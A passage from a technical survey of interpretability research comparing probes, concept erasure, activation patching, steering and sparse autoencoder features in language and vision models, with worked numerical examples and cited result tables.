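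When the word was masked, erasing information about where phrases start affected word prediction most in layers 5 and 7, though only slightly, and erasing information about where they end affected it most in layer 6. Even after the last layer, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.19%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.27%. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries mainly in its middle layers and mainly to predict masked words, since repeating a visible word hardly requires them.

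Erasing part of speech from one layer at a time can also give misleading results. Belrose and colleagues did this to BERT with LEACE and found little effect until layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers. They conclude that the effect is concentrated in layer 11. But Elazar and colleagues showed that later layers can make an erased property readable again, so erasing it from an early layer may have little effect only because later layers restore it.

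To prevent recovery, Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE before every layer. They fit the erasures in order, so that each one is calculated from activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. They measured the effect of scrubbing part of speech by the prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Guessing tokens by frequency |
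|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

This is strong evidence that these models rely on linearly readable information about part of speech, but the size of the effect is less certain. The scrubbed Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a method that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model that bad, so the scrubbing probably pushed its activations into states its layers couldn't process properly. An older erasure method raised the loss further in every model tested, to 4.69 in Pythia 12B, and Belrose and colleagues note that using it would have led them to overestimate the effect.

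### What this means for current models

The erasure experiments above used BERT, RoBERTa, LLaMA and Pythia, which are old or small by current standards, but some of their lessons don't depend on the model. For instance, a classifier can fail after an erasure even if the information is still there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removes directions associated with the language of a maths problem, then tests one probe trained before the removal and another trained afterwards. The second could still identify the language, but the paper makes no claim about whether the remaining information affects what the model writes.

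Newer methods for switching a property score better than those Canby and colleagues tested. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that reaches perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and is more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient methods in all but one set of grammatical tests. But the scores come from probes, so they measure how cleanly a method changes an activation. Researchers still have to check the model's output to find out whether it uses the property.

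Current models store information that their next-token predictions don't contain, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence of this in the residual stream. If every prompt produces a different final activation, that activation contains more information than the top-ranked token alone, because there are far more possible prompts than tokens in the vocabulary.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a more striking example, from prompts with several competing values. In one test, when the model gave a wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The paper describes such information as "present but not used". But the model may have used the information at the last layer to raise the right value's logit, just not enough to make it the highest. The top-ranked token alone can't show whether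 this happened. Comparing the right value's logit with those of values that never appeared in the prompt would help.

None of these results shows that a current model never uses a particular property. That claim would have to hold at every layer and for every output. BERT fills in one word and stops, but a chatbot writes long answers, and an activation that makes no difference to the next token may affect a token hundreds of positions later. An erasure experiment that measures only the next token therefore can't rule out that the chatbot uses the property.

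## Where do probes and patches disagree within one model?

Erasing a property tests whether a model uses what a probe has found. A more direct comparison is to run a probe and an intervention on the same network and check whether they pick out the same tokens, layers or directions. Often they don't, but many of these studies probe for one thing and measure the intervention's effect on another, which can produce a disagreement by itself.

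### The same token at different depths

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, to count the objects in an image. A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and processes each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the tiles through attention, and the network computes its answer from this token's final activation. The images contained one to ten black shapes, each filling one tile or three in a row, and the model learned to count them perfectly.

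Huang and Chang took an image with two objects and made a copy with one of them removed. In the early layers, moving the removed object's activation into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, much as adding the object to the image would. The other object looked the same in both images, but moving its middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. By the middle layers, attention has apparently brought information about the rest of the image to the unchanged object's tile.

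They then trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token:

| Layers | Probe on an object token | Patching an object that both images contain | Probe on the CLS token | Patching the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | low accuracy | no change | low accuracy | no change |
| Middle | weak but improving | gives the source image's count | above 90% | no change |
| Final | above 90% | no change | above 90% | gives the source image's count |

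Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers moves information from the object tokens to the CLS token. The CLS token already holds a fairly accurate count in these layers, but patching it there has no lasting effect because attention is still adding to it. In the final layers, attention no longer moves anything from the object tokens to the CLS token, so the accurate counts at the object tokens go unused. They call this account preliminary. One way to test it would be to block attention between these tokens, as Geva and colleagues did to study factual recall.

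With a four-object source image, patching an object token at layers 6 to 8 changed the count, but patching one at layers 9 to 11, the last three, did not. Patching after the last layer can't change the count because no later layer can use the token. After a patch at layer 9, however, later layers could still have used the token and apparently didn't.

The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The probe was trained to pick one of ten counts from one token in each of 750 images, which is fewer examples than the 768 numbers in each activation. The patch only had to change the answer from one count to another. A token could distinguish one object from two perfectly but seven from eight poorly. Still, the patches suggest that the information is incomplete. Moving one object's activation from a three-object image into an image that contained only that object raised the count to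 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all run through a single model.

Probing also fails to identify the most important layer in Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles both text and images. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between the model's average text embedding and its average image embedding. They projected this direction out of the activations at one layer while the model answered text-only questions. At layer 5, this lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation questions, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, but raised it by 5.6 points on questions about Boolean expressions, such as "True and not False". The same projection lowered navigation accuracy by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and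 by no more than 6 points at layers 0 to 4.

Their probes distinguished navigation prompts from Boolean ones. A probe that read the whole activation scored 100% at all 32 layers, because the two kinds of prompt use different words. A probe that read only the position along the chosen direction scored 100% at layer 5, but it also averaged 94.4% over layers 0 to 6 and 98.2% over layers 7 to 15. Random directions did nearly as well in these layers. The probe predicted the type of question rather than the model's answer, so there was little reason to expect its accuracy to peak where the direction most affects the answer.

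Chameleon-7B answered 42% of the navigation questions correctly before the projection and about 14% afterwards. Guessing "yes" or "no" should score around 50%, so losing spatial information can't fully explain the drop. The projection must also make the model give unusable answers more often, or push it towards wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on navigation prompts alone to predict whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start. In another model, Emu3-Chat, this probe was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common label. Yet the model answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation questions correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but doesn't use it. However, the probe worked best at the earliest layer, where the model probably hasn't followed the route yet. The probe may have relied on simple cues, such as how often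 "forward" appears, which the model would still have to combine into an answer.

### Directions that classify alike but act differently

Two probes at the same site can be equally accurate and still find directions with very different effects. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found this in LLaMA-2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*. Their prompts asked the model to mark statements TRUE or FALSE. They first patched activations from "The city of Toronto is in Canada" into a run on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to find where changing the activations affected the verdict. One such place was the end of the statement, so they trained their probes there.

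They compared logistic regression, the usual linear probe, with a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Both classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the activations of those statements along each direction. They measured how much of the distance between the model's usual responses to false and true statements each shift covered:

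| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

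For the city statements, the choice of probe mattered a lot in the 13B model but little in the 70B model. Logistic regression can find a direction that is tilted away from the truth direction, because the tilt reduces interference from other features.

Some of the gap may come from the size of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that, once it was added to the average false statement, the probe scored the result the same as the average true statement. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 0) and a logistic probe has the direction (1, 1). The mass-mean shift is (2, 0), but the logistic shift is only (1, 1), because the logistic probe gives both shifts the same score. The logistic shift is shorter and moves only half as far along the difference between the averages. In general, this scaling makes shifts smaller when their directions are further from that difference.

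The last two rows come from text that states no facts and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, probes trained on this text classified truth worse than chance, yet the mass-mean direction had a large effect. The direction looks like it has an effect without predicting truth, but the Spanish statements are a poor test of this because their truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 and the same probes classified them accurately.

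*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a model would develop a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, knowing whether one is true helps predict the text that follows. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly.

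The match between decoding and control also varies between models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as "Paris is part of France". They estimated a direction for each parent concept, then decoded an item's parent by finding the direction that best matched its activation. They also tried to steer the model, which means adding directions to its activations to change its output. For example, they subtracted the direction for France from the activation at "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the success rates for two of the four models:

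| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoding | Llama 3.2 3B: steering | Qwen3 14B: decoding | Qwen3 14B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Decoding and steering are different tasks, so a lower score for steering doesn't by itself show that a model doesn't use the information. Comparing models is more informative. For organisms, decoding was only 10 points worse in Qwen3 14B than in the Llama model, but steering was 53 points worse. Qwen3 may use other directions, or a nonlinear code that these directions miss. It may also recover the original parent from the earlier tokens of a long name, since the intervention changed only the last token.

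In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the learned directions succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length, so the choice of direction does matter where steering works. But directions learned in one domain could often be used to decode parents in another domain and not to steer the model there. The features that let a probe recognise a parent across domains are apparently not the ones the model's answer depends on.

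*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result for financial choices. It finds a direction in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper. The direction generalises to new prompts, but steering along it doesn't reliably change how much risk the model takes.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

A probe's direction may combine several features, only some of which affect the output. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of reusable parts. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into thousands of feature strengths *f*ᵢ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction *d*ᵢ for each feature and approximates the activation as

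*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant vector. Researchers usually name a feature after the words that activate it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that such names often fail to describe a feature's effect. They first apply the logit lens to *d*ᵢ, which gives the 20 tokens most closely associated with the feature, then calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among these 20.
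- The output score measures how probable the associated tokens become after "In my experience," when the experimenter greatly strengthens the feature.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and near zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Between these regions, both scores were low. One feature in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write about hair.

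A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. When Arad and colleagues strengthened the "primary" feature enough, the model repeated "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". The score didn't reflect this effect because the output didn't shift towards the feature's own associated words.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the measured effect of a patch can also depend on which output is checked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swaps activations between points where a model is about to mention different candidate answers. The swaps often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper calls this comparison exploratory and does not conclude that the final answer is insensitive to these activations.

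Filtering features by output score improves steering in some cases but not others. Arad and colleagues found that keeping only features with high output scores raised the average result on a standard benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. (The nearly threefold gain they report is relative to lower scores from an earlier study.) *From Input to Output* (2026) tests a filter that uses both a feature's inputs and its effects. In layer 20 of the 2B model, this filter did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse there than no filter.

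Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to take apart a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to judge factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to answer incorrectly. If the probe's direction is *w*, its score is, apart from a constant,

*w* · *h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ)

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by sensitivity, the average size of the gradient of the "True" minus "False" logit difference with respect to *f*ᵢ. The gradient measures how fast this difference would change if the feature became slightly stronger. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though random rankings would share fewer than one on average.

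Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of features by subtracting their contributions, *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ, from the activation. Ablating 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features near the top of only the probe's ranking changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with shared features changing 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

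The sensitivity ranking itself comes from gradients of the output, so some advantage for the shared features was to be expected. Sensitivity alone was not enough, however. With 16 features in each group and five repetitions, the average results were:

| Features ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
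| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Both rankings leave out *f*ᵢ, the strength of the feature. Ablating an inactive feature does nothing, however closely it aligns with the probe or how steep its gradient is. The group in the first row takes strength into account. Tiwari and colleagues selected it to reproduce the probe's score with few features, without using the model's output, and ablating it changed almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction (18.1%). The experiment therefore shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features affect the model's answers, but that the features behind the probe's score are a good guide, at least for this probe.

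Of the 90 answers that changed in one test of the shared features, 86 went from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most answers could only change in that direction. The test changed 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a smaller ratio than 86 to 4. All these results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

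The truth probe predicts whether a statement is true, not how the model will answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, removed this difference by fitting linear probes to the model's own log-probability for the answer. They then used the probes to predict how much ablating each feature would change the output. Across four combinations of models and autoencoders, the probes predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients.

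A score below 50% may again reflect a difference in location rather than probes that pointed the wrong way. The probes read only the last token, while the ablation changed many positions. If a feature is active only at earlier tokens, the probes imply no change, whatever the ablation does.

### Effects where a probe finds nothing

The opposite mismatch, where an activation matters but a probe fails on it, also needs careful checking. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found a direction whose removal had a far larger effect than removing random directions. A probe along this direction distinguished navigation from Boolean prompts with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. But removing the direction barely affected navigation; the large effect was on questions about coloured objects, which the probe did not test. A probe on the whole activation scored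 100%, so other directions contained the information.

Probes and patches can really disagree when the site encodes information nonlinearly. If the output is the XOR of two evenly split bits at the site, a linear probe does no better than chance, but patching in an activation with one bit changed always flips the output. Huang and Chang trained only linear probes, so a nonlinear code could explain part of their result for the middle layers.

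A more powerful probe doesn't help if the site holds an intermediate quantity that predicts the label only in combination with something stored elsewhere. Suppose the site in wiring 3 of the small network stored only *v*, and *u* were an independent coin flip. No probe at that site could predict the output better than chance, but flipping *v* would flip the output on every prompt.

In less extreme cases, the choice of score can hide the information. Suppose each half of an image contains between 0 and 4 objects, with all combinations equally likely, and a site stores only the number in the left half. Changing that number from 1 to 3 raises the total by 2 on every image. But a probe that predicts the total from this site is right only 20% of the time, no better than always answering 4, the most common total. The probe's probabilities do improve, because knowing the left number reduces the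 uncertainty about the total from 3.0 bits to 2.3. This improvement would show up in a measure of usable information but not in accuracy. A probe for the number in the left half would score 100%, but the researcher would have to think of training one.

The middle-layer object tokens in the counting model may hold a partial result like this. That would explain why patching them moves the count towards the source image's count, but often not all the way. Probing them for the number of objects in different parts of the image could test this.

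Finally, probes and patches can disagree when a property never varies in the data. If every prompt is in English, a researcher can't train a probe for language, because there is only one label. Yet the model may use the language to choose its next word, and patching in an activation from a French prompt could change the answer.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *c*, where *c* is 1 on every prompt in the data. One network outputs *x*, and another outputs *x* + 5(*c* − 1). Their outputs are identical on all these prompts, so we can't distinguish them by analyzing ordinary runs. Setting *c* to 2 leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5. The same construction works for any direction along which the observed activations don't vary, and the intervention's effect can be of any size and either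 sign.

In a small sample, activations don't vary along most directions. Guo and colleagues grouped their test prompts by task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group. Eleven activations can differ in at most ten independent directions, out of the thousands in the space, and nearly all of a typical steering shift lay outside those ten. More varied prompts would cover more directions. But if activations don't vary along a direction on any ordinary prompt, a change along it creates an off-distribution activation, and the effect may have little to do with how the model normally works.

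## When does patching group activations wrongly?

Researchers usually want to know which differences between activations matter on ordinary prompts. A patching experiment shows what the network computes from the patched state, but that state is artificial. Patching can therefore separate activations whose difference ordinarily has no effect, or group together activations whose difference ordinarily matters.

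### States that no prompt produces

Replacing the whole activation at a site inserts a vector that some prompt produces, but the surrounding state comes from a different prompt, and the two may never normally occur together, as in wiring 4 of the small network. Replacing only part of an activation can also push the activation itself off-distribution.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching can produce an activation unlike the network's ordinary ones. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swaps like this always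 stay among the ordinary activations only if each number can take any of its values whatever the other numbers are. The numbers in real activations are usually correlated, and correlated numbers don't meet this condition.

They also measured the divergence in Llama models for three common interventions:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its reconstruction.
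- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to patch, using gradient descent to find those that best produce the output the researcher expects.

With all three, the changed activations were further from ordinary ones than comparable sets of ordinary activations were from each other.

Divergence is often harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector *v* for which W*v* = 0, then *v* doesn't affect the result, because W(*h* + *v*) = W*h*. Later layers may also use only the sign of a number in the activation. If that number is usually 3 for long sentences and 1 for short ones, changing it to 1 for a long sentence creates a state that never otherwise occurs but doesn't change the output.

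It becomes harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with an activation of four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and three units. Each unit outputs the value of its formula if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

- Unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

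The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
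| Ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to A as intended, so we can't tell from the answers alone that the two vectors produce A differently. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0) does so through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates, while (0, 0, 1, 1) does so through unit 1, as some ordinary A inputs do.

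An unusual state may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, whose score is the output of unit 3 plus a number *c* from the context, minus 1. In ordinary runs, the network answers C only if *c* is above 1.25. When the change has activated unit 3, the network answers C if *c* is above 0.75. An experimenter who tests only values of *c* below 0.75 will conclude that the changed activation acts like an ordinary A.

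### How often does a patch work for the wrong reason?

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful patches rely on a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which interventions depended on them.

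An activation's distance from ordinary activations was a poor indicator that a patch had worked through a planted pathway. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In all four models, successful patches that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to an ordinary activation than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the model's choice, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change.

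A test of the later layers worked better. It keeps each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The test worked well for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

In the unmodified models, the test found no successful whole-activation patch that depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. For the other standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes did. This is good evidence against errors that depend on out-of-range neurons, but the test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways with in-range neurons, so errors of that kind could be common and go undetected.

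The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using either the direction it had originally found or the direction of greatest variation, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

A penalty during training can make DAS less likely to use such pathways. Grant and colleagues use one that pulls each patched activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. Liu and Chen instead penalise unusual activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they also prevented DAS from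 using the genuine directions, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes used the planted pathways, so the penalty works only if a genuine direction is available.

### Waking a dormant direction

Patching along a single direction can change the output even when replacing the whole activation does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts about Paris and −1 on prompts about Rome, but it is disconnected from the output because no later layer reads it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every prompt even though later layers do read it. Its value equals the site's contribution to the "Paris" minus "Rome" logit difference.

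To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter changes only the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

patched = target + (*v* · source − *v* · target) *v*

With a Paris source, (1, 0), and a Rome target, (−1, 0), the results are:

| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
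| The first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The source and target differ along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 because their first numbers differ. But patching along the diagonal moves both numbers, so it also changes the second number, which later layers read. The output moves towards "Paris", so the diagonal seems to store the city. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has the largest effect, so a method that searches for large effects will tend to find that mixture.

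They found this in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, where the model uses the order of the names to choose which one to give. They looked for name order at the last token, both in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the average drop in the logit difference in favor of the right name, as a percentage of its original value. A drop above 100% means the average preference switches to the wrong name.

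| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(For the residual stream, "the next step" means the three attention heads that matter most for this task.)

In the MLP, most of the learned direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output step ignores. That step turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as faithful to the model's computation. They also found misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction in an MLP could make the model give a different fact's answer, although replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

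### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

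The definition does depend on how one divides up the activation. Makelov and colleagues give an example in which the input *x* produces the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. In these coordinates, the third number carries *x* to the output, while the first is disconnected and the second dormant. Patching along (1, 1, 0) gives the same output as patching the third number, so it looks like an illusion. But we can also divide the activation along three other perpendicular directions:

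- (1, 1, 0), which varies with the input and affects the output
- (1, −1, 2), which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output
- (−1, 1, 1), which affects the output but doesn't vary with the input

Now (1, 1, 0) is the genuine carrier. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours either description.

Makelov and colleagues point this out themselves. They reply that in a real transformer, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though MLPs and attention heads seem to do different kinds of work.

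They also consider whether the MLP contains two signals that cancel. In the two-number example, the diagonals contribute 1 and −1, which add up to the whole patch's effect of zero. They think this is unlikely, partly because strong signals should rarely cancel so exactly. They also found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such an effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

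Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) have since proved, in *Whose Effect Is It?*, that for changes small enough to treat as linear, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training matters a great deal here, because the usual objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects and so favours such parts.

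In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where whole-activation patching had no significant positive effect. DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole prompt. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole patch, most of its excess over that effect disappeared. This supports the reply's point about training, at least for the size of the effects.

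Comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation doesn't settle whether the direction is an illusion. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%), while the disputed direction in the three-number example has exactly the same effect as the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz treat the remaining disagreement as a question of interpretation. An effect that whole-activation patching doesn't produce may come from a hidden structure in the network or from the patching method itself.

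Both sides can still agree on the groups. The Paris and Rome activations belong in the same group when the site is the whole two-number activation, because they have the same effect there, but in different groups when the site is only the part along (1, 1)/√2, where their effects differ. Both groupings are correct for their own site, and the mistake is to use the grouping for the part as evidence about the grouping for the whole activation.

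### Later layers that make up for the change

A patch may also have too little effect because later layers make up for part of the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and found that another layer compensated. It also found late MLPs that lower the score of the most likely token. The models were trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

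Some of this compensation is a side effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output step. Removing a head's output can shorten the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit of the right answer and the rest of the network contributes 10. If removing the head enlarges the rest by 2%, the logit falls from 12 to 10.2 instead of 10, so the rescaling makes up for a tenth of the head's contribution.

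Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on the tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They warn that self-repair, their name for compensation in general, varies so much between tokens that an average is hard to interpret.

"Self-repair" suggests that something switches on when a component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are always at work. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, giving just one or two neurons the values they have for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the logit margin for the right verdict. Instead of only swapping these values, they moved them by degrees. Let λ be 1 when a neuron has its own value,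 −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later part of the network to the verdict was then close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

If γ is negative, the later parts always counteract the earlier neurons, so weakening the neurons' signal also weakens the opposition. Suppose the earlier neurons contribute 3λ directly and the later parts contribute −λ. An ordinary patch moves λ from 1 to −1, which lowers the direct contribution by 6 and raises the later parts' contribution by 2. The later parts seem to have repaired a third of the loss, even though no new mechanism has switched on.

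The neurons could influence 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% above, which is a share of a head's direct effect on selected tokens.

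Ahmad and colleagues have only limited evidence for presenting this as a single explanation for self-repair. They chose the 81 directions for their effect on the scores of words about truth, which each direction raises or lowers, so opposition may be less common elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on the John and Mary task followed the same rule, so the other three may involve other mechanisms.

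Partial compensation shrinks an effect without eliminating it, so the exact causal partition stays the same. It can still merge groups when the output is only the top-ranked token, or when the researcher ignores small effects. Complete compensation merges groups no matter how precisely the researcher measures the output. Suppose three sites each hold a copy of the same bit, and a later layer outputs the majority value. Changing one copy never changes the output, so patching any one site puts 0 and 1 in the same group, even though the output depends only on these copies. Path patching can sometimes still show that a later layer reads the site.

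### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

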